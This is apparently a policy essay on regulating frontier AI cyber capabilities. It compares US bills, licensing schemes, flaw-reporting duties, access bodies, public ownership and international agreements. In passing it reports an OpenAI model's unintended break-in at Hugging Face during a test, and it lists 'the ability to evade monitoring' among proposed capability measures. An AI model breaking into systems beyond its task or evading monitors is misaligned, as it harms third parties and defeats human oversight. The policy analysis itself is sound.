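Trahan's July bill would have stopped states from adding their own disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties for frontier models, targeting laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. The Foundation for American Innovation traces this restriction to an earlier draft of nearly 300 pages, which was heavily criticized for overriding state law. The revised version would not override stronger state laws. It still contains no binding federal safety standards, so Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three bills.

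### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require approval before a company releases an advanced model and, like FRONTIER, would rely on independent verification organisations for assessments. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. A large difference is that Congress would have voted for it and everybody could read it.

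The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced an outline of the bill on 19 November. The bill would include civil penalties, emergency powers and a "floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, are still collecting comments on the text.

Their draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a given level of human oversight.

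Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This fits the Hugging Face case closely, because OpenAI did not intend the break-in and Hugging Face had not agreed to the test. It would do less about an insider who deliberately used a model to attack someone, because the attack would be intentional and already a crime.

Liability is difficult to write into law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different blueprint, calls it the "hardest piece to pin down". If a law contains only the principle that developers must pay for severe harm, a court has to work out how much care would have been enough.

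Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the emergency power would start almost at once. If the bill became law in February 2027, the standards would take effect in August 2028. Open-weight models lag the leading models by about half a year, so the wait would be about three times as long as they might need to catch up.

None of the bills is likely to become law soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. Democrats then take control of both houses, which should help, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Meanwhile, the White House is acting without a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

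### Licensing large training runs

Just Security's essay on Mythos Preview proposed something stricter than state law in April. It starts from the chips. A handful of companies make the specialised chips that frontier models need, and most developers use them through a small number of cloud providers, so governments could control access to them. The essay proposes that they:

1. require a licence for any training run above a set amount of computing
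2. let developers use the largest clusters only if they assess a model's risks before deployment
3. give a regulator the power to test a finished model and pause its deployment if its capabilities cross a line defined in advance

The line would be a level of harm, such as California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission or a new agency could enforce it. The essay compares the pause to a bank stress test and argues that it would not slow innovation because the regulator "only enters when the developer wants to make the model broadly available". This is hard to reconcile with the first step, in which the government licenses training runs and so is involved well before release.

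A more serious problem is that the pause would have had no effect in the case that prompted the essay, because Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview broadly. The training licence could have applied to Anthropic earlier, but only if it came with conditions on what the company did afterwards.

### Computing thresholds, open models and delay

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to run safety evaluations on large models and build in a "kill switch", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Critics said that computing power was the wrong measure of risk and that the kill switch requirement would discourage open models.

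They had a point about using training compute as the measure. A model can become much better at hacking without a new training run of record size, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. A threshold that counted only the original run could fail to cover such a model, which is presumably why FRONTIER also counts later modifications. Better training methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of skill. No training threshold would cover a cheap model used inside a well-designed search program like Aisle's.

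Governments can instead test what a model can do, as under Executive Order 14409, but only once the model exists. A government that wants to act before training needs something it can measure by then, and computing power is about the only option. It seems reasonable to use computing power to decide which developers must notify the government, and tests to decide whether a model needs restricting.

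Open-weight models are harder to control because a regulator must act before an American company publishes a model's parameters. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a July bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. No developer can do that to a copy on somebody else's computer. Read strictly, the requirement would effectively ban publishing the strongest models in the United States, while Moonshot continued to publish its own in Beijing. American defenders might then rely on Chinese models for the work that open weights do best.

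Delay depends partly on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a rule requiring approval before release can bind developers only as far as CAISI can enforce it. If five frontier developers each released six models a year, and a team of evaluators needed 30 days for each model, the evaluations would take 900 days of work a year. CAISI would need at least three teams working year-round. With only two, the queue would grow, and officials would have to choose between delaying models and approving them without a full evaluation.

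A review that had to finish before anyone outside the company could use a model would hurt security as well as sales, because defenders would get the model later. Giving vetted defenders access during the review would avoid most of the harm to security, but would bring back the problem of who chooses them.

### Which forms of leverage the rules reach

The table compares the main provisions of each instrument with the four forms of leverage.

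| | Store of unpatched flaws | Choice of who gets access | Sudden withdrawal | Internal use, including attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | No | No | No | Risk summaries in California |
| EU AI Act | No | No | Officials can order one | Unclear |
| FRONTIER, July version | No | Restrictions made public | Limits on federal orders | Framework, audits and emergency orders |
| MONITOR | No | Approval before release | No protection for users | Little, as approval concerns release |
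| SAFE AI draft | No | Government can block release | Officials can order one | Tests beforehand, standards and liability |
| Just Security's proposal | No | Pause before broad release | No protection for users | Only through training licences |

As the first column shows, none of these instruments has a main provision requiring developers to report a flaw to the software's maker by a deadline. FRONTIER's security duties concern the model's parameters, so the theft of only a list of unpatched flaws would not clearly be a reportable incident. A simple rule could fill the gap by requiring developers to report a serious flaw within a set time after confirming it. The rule would need an exception for cases where maintainers are overwhelmed. The report should go to the software's maker, because a duty to tell the government first would resemble China's.

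The rules also do little about who gets early access. FRONTIER would make a company publish the restrictions on each model, so a hospital supplier might learn that it had been left out, but the company would not have to explain why or reconsider. Some proposals would give decisions about access to an independent body without a new statute.

Most of the instruments make users more likely to lose access to a model, because they give officials more ways to switch it off. The kill-switch bill would also ensure that a shutdown could be carried out. That may be worth having in an emergency, but a ministry that relied on the model would be no better protected than in June. The bills' main provisions do not require a company to give notice before it withdraws a model for its own reasons.

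The proposals have improved most on internal use. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other groups in asking the Senate to require independent evaluations before both internal and external deployment. The SAFE AI draft would provide something close to this. A government evaluator working inside Anthropic might have seen the store of flaws growing before April, and might notice an employee running a model for no good reason. But the evaluator would also be a government employee with access to thousands of unpatched flaws, so the law would have to specify whether they could tell the NSA about them.

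### Would licensing protect the largest developers?

A familiar objection to licensing is that only big companies can afford it. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of the budget of a company spending $10 billion a year, and 10% of the budget of one spending $200 million. Delay would also hurt the small company more, because a large one can keep selling its older models while it waits for approval.

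FRONTIER's tiers address much of this. In the July version, a start-up that had spent $900 million on AI development over three years would still be in the lowest tier. But the exemption leaves a gap, because a small company with a Mythos-class model could do as much damage as a large one. MONITOR's approval requirement would probably give large developers more of an advantage, depending on how long approvals took.

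Some evidence suggests that leading companies favor licensing. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated it when ChatGPT was new. Industry groups have generally been less keen. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice feared that an "aggressive auditing regime" would expose entrepreneurs' trade secrets.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained and published in October, points to the danger that a leading developer may gain more from weak rules that block stronger ones than from strict rules that keep out competitors. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened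 more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). FRONTIER's July version used almost the same figures, so they cannot fully explain the criticism. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft after a backlash from safety advocates.

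Entrenchment would also affect the forms of leverage differently. With fewer suppliers, customers would depend more on each one and be more exposed if it withdrew. But fewer companies would know about unpatched flaws, and there would be fewer places to steal a model from. I would give little weight to that benefit while open-weight models remain only months behind.

### What appeals and published criteria would change

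Dean Ball objects in Hyperdimensional that licensing may simply move the power from executives to officials. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote in June that even the administration did not seem to know which safety standards it would accept. A company with no rule to follow has to please officials instead.

Published criteria would help most with this. A developer could prepare for the tests, a small company could find out whether the rules covered it, and outsiders could notice if officials treated two similar models differently. But a company that knows every question can train its model to do well on the test, so the government could publish the threshold and the procedure while keeping the questions secret.

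Appeals would force officials to explain themselves, but the rulings may come too late. The Washington appeals court took 200 days to rule on Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon. At that pace, a 45-day order under FRONTIER and a 90-day order after it would both expire before the court ruled. The bill's quick hearing would therefore be more useful than its right to go to court. Further appeals would go to the same Washington court, which deferred to the government in the Pentagon case.

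A company may also decide not to appeal. Anthropic negotiated in June instead of suing over the export controls, and a developer that wants government contracts or a quick approval for its next model will often do the same. FRONTIER's time limits on orders and its requirement to send each order to Congress would apply even if the company did not appeal.

Only the developer could request a hearing under FRONTIER. A hospital that lost access to a model it relied on would have no right to a hearing, whether the government ordered the shutdown or the company chose it.

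## Proposals to move access decisions out of developers' hands

The bills before Congress would mostly regulate how developers test and release models. They would do little to settle which hospitals or power companies should get a dangerous model early, or how quickly a developer must report the flaws it finds. Other proposals would take those decisions away from developers, or at least let someone else overrule them.

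### An independent body to run Glasswing

One proposal came from Anthropic itself, which wrote when it launched Project Glasswing that "an independent, third-party body" including companies and public organisations might eventually be the ideal home for such work. It did not explain who would appoint the body or whether Anthropic would have to obey it.

Free Systems proposes that the body have its own board, funding and decision-making process, so that OpenAI could join without submitting to a competitor. Every frontier developer would need to belong. Membership would be legally voluntary, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft could refuse to host models from developers that stayed out, cutting them off from their main route to customers.

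The essay draws on older examples of industries that regulated themselves. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because a meltdown at one plant would have turned the public against them all. The industry's safety record improved markedly. Underwriters Laboratories, a private organisation that tests products, became hard to avoid once building codes, insurers and shops relied on its certificates. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company's decisions about posts, but no other company has joined it.

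The essay would rely on the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public, to make members keep their promises. The online advertising industry already uses this approach. Companies publicly promise to follow a shared code, and the commission may treat a broken promise as deception. The industry's own body has taken more than 120 compliance actions. The weakness is that the commission has to choose to act, and a developer could give up its membership before breaking the rules.

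The essay does not settle who would pay. If developers made donations, they could stop giving to punish a decision they disliked. A fixed levy would be safer. A levy of 0.1% on five developers, each with annual revenue of $20 billion, would raise $100 million a year.

Such a body would mainly reduce a developer's power to choose whom to protect first. The developer would still know about unpatched flaws and could still run the model internally. Established companies could also use the body to keep out competitors, a danger the essay acknowledges. So far, Anthropic has instead put Glasswing's members into its own verification programme.

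### Published criteria and a right of appeal

A more modest reform would leave decisions with the developer but require it to publish its criteria, give written reasons and accept the ruling of an outside appeal panel. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish requirements for their basic tiers, so the main additions would be the written reasons and the outside appeal.

Choosing the criteria would be harder than publishing them. In June, Anthropic estimated that for most Glasswing members, an attack could affect 100 million people. A threshold at that level would exclude every utility in Barbados, a country of about 300,000. A rule based on the share of a country's population affected would be fairer to small countries but would admit many more organisations. A rule that favoured democracies would require somebody to judge which governments qualified, including allies that were becoming less democratic,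 and company staff have no public mandate to do that.

Appeals would also have to be fast. If a hospital supplier waited as long as Anthropic did for the Washington appeals court, the capability it sought might be available in a downloadable model by the time it won. A panel of security specialists and lawyers with a two-week deadline would be more useful than a court.

However, because only refused applicants would appeal, the panel would hear about hospitals that a developer had wrongly refused but would not learn when the developer had given access to spies. The panel might gradually become too generous as a result. Random checks of successful applications would help to correct this.

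### Wider access and money for repairs

Schneier and Lie would let many more people use the models under supervision. Schneier on Security gives the example of people who work with cardiologists on medical device security and know things about the devices that Anthropic's engineers do not. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic itself wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

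The Stimson Center accepts that temporarily restricting Mythos Preview may have been right, but thinks governments and companies now put too much effort into controlling access. It would rather they spent the money on faster patching and on tools that recognise intruders by their behaviour, whichever flaw they used. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has proposed cutting CISA's 2027 budget by $700 million, which is 20 times the size of Anthropic's fund for open-source security.

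Paying people to fix the reported flaws would cost much less than that. In November, maintainers had 4,458 reports from Anthropic with no known patch. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year and can fix 100 flaws in that time, clearing the queue would take about 45 engineers a year and cost $9 million. Handling another 21 reports a day would take 77 engineers and cost about $15 million a year.

These figures are illustrative, and money would not solve everything. An engineer who has never seen a project's code may write a bad patch, so its volunteer maintainers would still have to check the work. Anthropic is supporting Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers process reports. Even good patches do nothing until users install them, and small utilities often lack the staff for that too.

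Wider access also creates more opportunities for misuse. Researchers could work on a secure platform that records what they do and prevents them from copying the model, but an insider might still remember or photograph a valuable flaw. Paying for repairs has no comparable drawback. It would reduce the number of unpatched flaws, and so the leverage of anyone who knew about them, including thieves and foreign governments that would ignore access rules.

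### A duty to report flaws

The US government's equities process for secret flaws offers a model for a reporting deadline, which the main bills lack. It presumes disclosure, requires a reason for delay and reviews each delay later. A version for companies could work like this:

1. Within a day of confirming a serious flaw, the developer records a fingerprint of it in a public register.
2. Within 14 days, it reports the flaw to the software's maker.
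3. If it wants more time, it asks an independent board, which reviews any delay every 30 days.
4. Each year the developer publishes how many flaws it found, reported and held back.

The board would have an easier job than its government counterpart. An agency may want to keep a flaw secret so that it can use it for spying, but a developer has no lawful reason to break into anyone's system. The board would mostly have to decide whether a delay would make users safer, for example when a maintainer had asked for one.

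The clearest objection comes from maintainers, some of whom asked Anthropic in May to slow its reporting. Anthropic estimated that it had by then reported 530 serious flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75. It had another 827 ready to report. Sending them all within 14 days would have raised the total number of serious reports to more than two and a half times what it was.

Exceptions for overwhelmed maintainers would therefore be common. Even so, the rule would reduce the developer's leverage, because a maintainer who knows about a flaw can warn users before a patch is ready. The maintainer could also choose which reports to read first, instead of leaving that to Anthropic.

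A developer could avoid the deadline by taking longer to confirm its findings, and Anthropic already had about 28,000 unreviewed candidates in November. The rule would need a second deadline by which the developer must either review any candidate the model rated as serious or offer it to the maintainer unchecked.

### Competing private verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed a system of "regulatory markets", which Dean Ball has applied to frontier AI. As Hyperdimensional describes it, elected officials would decide how much risk the public should bear, and private bodies would work out how to test whether a company met that standard. A public authority would oversee these bodies. Competition among them should encourage them to improve their tests as the technology changes.

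Ball uses two disputes over Fable 5 to show how politicians and a specialist body would divide the work. Politicians can judge, without running any tests, whether it was fair of Anthropic to secretly give some users worse answers. The specialist body would judge how serious Amazon's jailbreak was, because that is a technical question.

Competition could also make the verifiers lenient, since a developer would prefer a verifier that was likely to approve its model. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their products, and the agencies gave top ratings to many products that later failed. A public authority could reduce this danger by assigning verifiers at random and revoking the licences of those that missed serious problems.

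Private verifiers would mostly constrain releases and, if the law allowed, internal use, but they could also check applicants for access. For example, an accredited body might certify that a water company was genuine and had adequate security, and every developer would have to accept the certificate. The company would not have to prove itself to each developer separately, and no single developer could quietly judge it unworthy.

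Outside auditing has made more progress in Washington than the other proposals. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on outside assessors, as do the audits due under the White House's year-end deadline. But the risk of leniency is greatest when developers choose and pay their own auditors.

### Public ownership

After Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it might be better if building artificial general intelligence "were a government project". In Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute takes the idea seriously, arguing that a democratic state is accountable to all its people, whereas a company mainly serves its customers and investors. Wroe also fears that a company whose AI could improve itself might turn a small lead into a permanent one. Wroe does not clearly recommend nationalisation, but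 argues that governments cannot remain only customers and occasional regulators.

Public ownership would transfer all four kinds of private leverage to the state, which appeals to people worried about unelected executives. But the state would then have the model as well as an army, police and official secrecy. The NSA, which already keeps some software flaws secret, could ask a sister agency for thousands more. Foreigners would gain little, since they cannot vote in American elections.

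A government can also take control without buying a company, either by contract, as with Starshield, or by law, as the Pentagon threatened to do with Claude.

Countries without a frontier developer might prefer to own one together. In November 2025, the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* publicised a plan by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others for "mid-sized economies" to develop advanced models jointly. It warned that countries unable to do so would have to choose between dependence and weakness.

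Woodward and Rogoyski's estimates suggest that one model and the computers to train it would cost $4 billion to $8 billion. If ten countries split that, each would pay $400 million to $800 million, plus the cost of keeping up. Many rich countries could afford this, but they would still have to import the chips, and the US government might block the sale. They would also have to agree on who could use the model in a crisis.

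### The Paris Call and the UN request

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six governments and ten companies, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. On either count, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

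The signatories promised to build a common framework for testing frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results, and share warnings about serious cyber incidents. Developers agreed to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and to be able to shut down models under their control, including models they use internally.

The promise about internal use is valuable because many laws barely cover such use. But the text sets no common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power. It also neither gives anyone a right to use a model nor requires developers to report flaws to software makers. A country that signed would therefore learn more about the danger without necessarily getting better tools to deal with it. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international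 AI standards to the G20 in 2027.

At a summit in Barbados two weeks after the Paris meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that AI companies should be accountable in the way makers of aircraft and medicines are, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

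The UN request addresses dependent states more directly than the Paris Call. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Guterres believes countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted every country to have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that people at the summit proposed regional pools of AI chips for countries that cannot afford their own.

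An agreement would need the United States and China, because their companies make nearly all the most capable models. The US government has shown little interest in outside control. In September, President Trump brought AI executives together to sign an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). An earlier campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, has more than 300 prominent supporters, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. It asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026, a deadline they are about to miss.

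### OpenAI's capability limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, as a way to preserve human control (*People must remain in control of the future*). A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

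OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the next two words of a text. The product is 1/16, the square root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. A model that assigned 1/2 to both words would have a perplexity of 2. Developers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

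In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company published its perplexity scores even though they help competitors. A researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, thought perplexity was a better guide than computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers.

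Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's article on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures, but pointed out that the measure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

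凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also argues that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways.

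Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence for the first objection. It differs from Kimi K3 mainly in its training after pretraining, so the two models should have about the same pretraining loss, yet the newer one is much better at attacking networks. Under a limit based on loss alone, they would have counted as equally capable. However, Pachocki proposed using other measurements as well as loss, and Kaplan suggests three: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

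Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would rather put such controls into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sets out Amodei's five principles, which include giving evaluators the same access as employees and limiting how fast AI can improve itself. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that states should be free to go further than federal law, but thinks Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate".

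Either plan would do little about the cyber leverage developers already have, because both mainly concern models more powerful than today's. A shared limit might let slower developers catch up with the leader, but developers that reached the limit would keep their stockpiles of software flaws and their power to choose customers. Moonshot also has not agreed to stop at the limit.

### A water utility in a country at odds with Washington

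In a hypothetical case, a utility supplies water to 600,000 people in a country with no frontier developer. It uses control software from a small local company and wants to check it for flaws with a Mythos-class model. The country's government has just imposed a tax on American technology companies, and the US government is threatening to retaliate.

The table compares the present rules with three of the proposals. The last three rows assume that the institution exists and has real authority.

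| Arrangement | Who decides | On what ground | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's most restricted tier | Anthropic, after a review with the US government | Lawful need, plus any concern officials raise | Its guide mentions no appeal |
| Independent body | The body's staff | Published criteria on need and security | The utility, to a separate panel |
| American public ownership | US officials | The national interest, which may include the tax dispute | Probably nobody abroad, unless Congress allows it |
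| Multinational developer | A board that member states appoint | Rules the members have agreed | The utility, if its country is a member |

Under the present rules, the utility might wait indefinitely without learning whether Anthropic doubted its security or officials wanted to pressure its government. An independent body would have to tell it the reason. The tax would not be a valid reason for refusal, but a real risk that the utility's government would seize the model and use it for attacks might be. The utility could address that concern by accepting a version that scans code without writing exploits.

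Even if the body approved the utility's access, the Commerce Department could still bar the utility from the model, as it barred all foreign nationals from two models in June. Moving the body to Geneva would not prevent this, because American export controls would still apply to an American model. If the body refused to cooperate with a political order, it would lose access to the model.

As a compromise, the body's American staff could run the scan and send the utility a list of flaws. An order like June's, which covered access to the models, might not forbid this, although officials could write a broader one. But the utility would have to reveal its weaknesses in detail to people under American jurisdiction during a dispute with the American government, and it might reasonably refuse.

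If the US government owned the developer, the access decision would be clearer but probably worse for the utility, because the officials making it would belong to the government that was threatening retaliation. No multinational developer could help the utility in 2026, but one would protect it better if the utility's country had joined before the dispute began and the other members were willing to displease the US government.

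The utility's best option for now may be Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it could run on a regional pool of chips like the one proposed in Barbados. Neither the US government nor an American AI developer could stop it from using a copy it already had. The utility would need people who could check the model's findings, and its small supplier would still have to write the patches.
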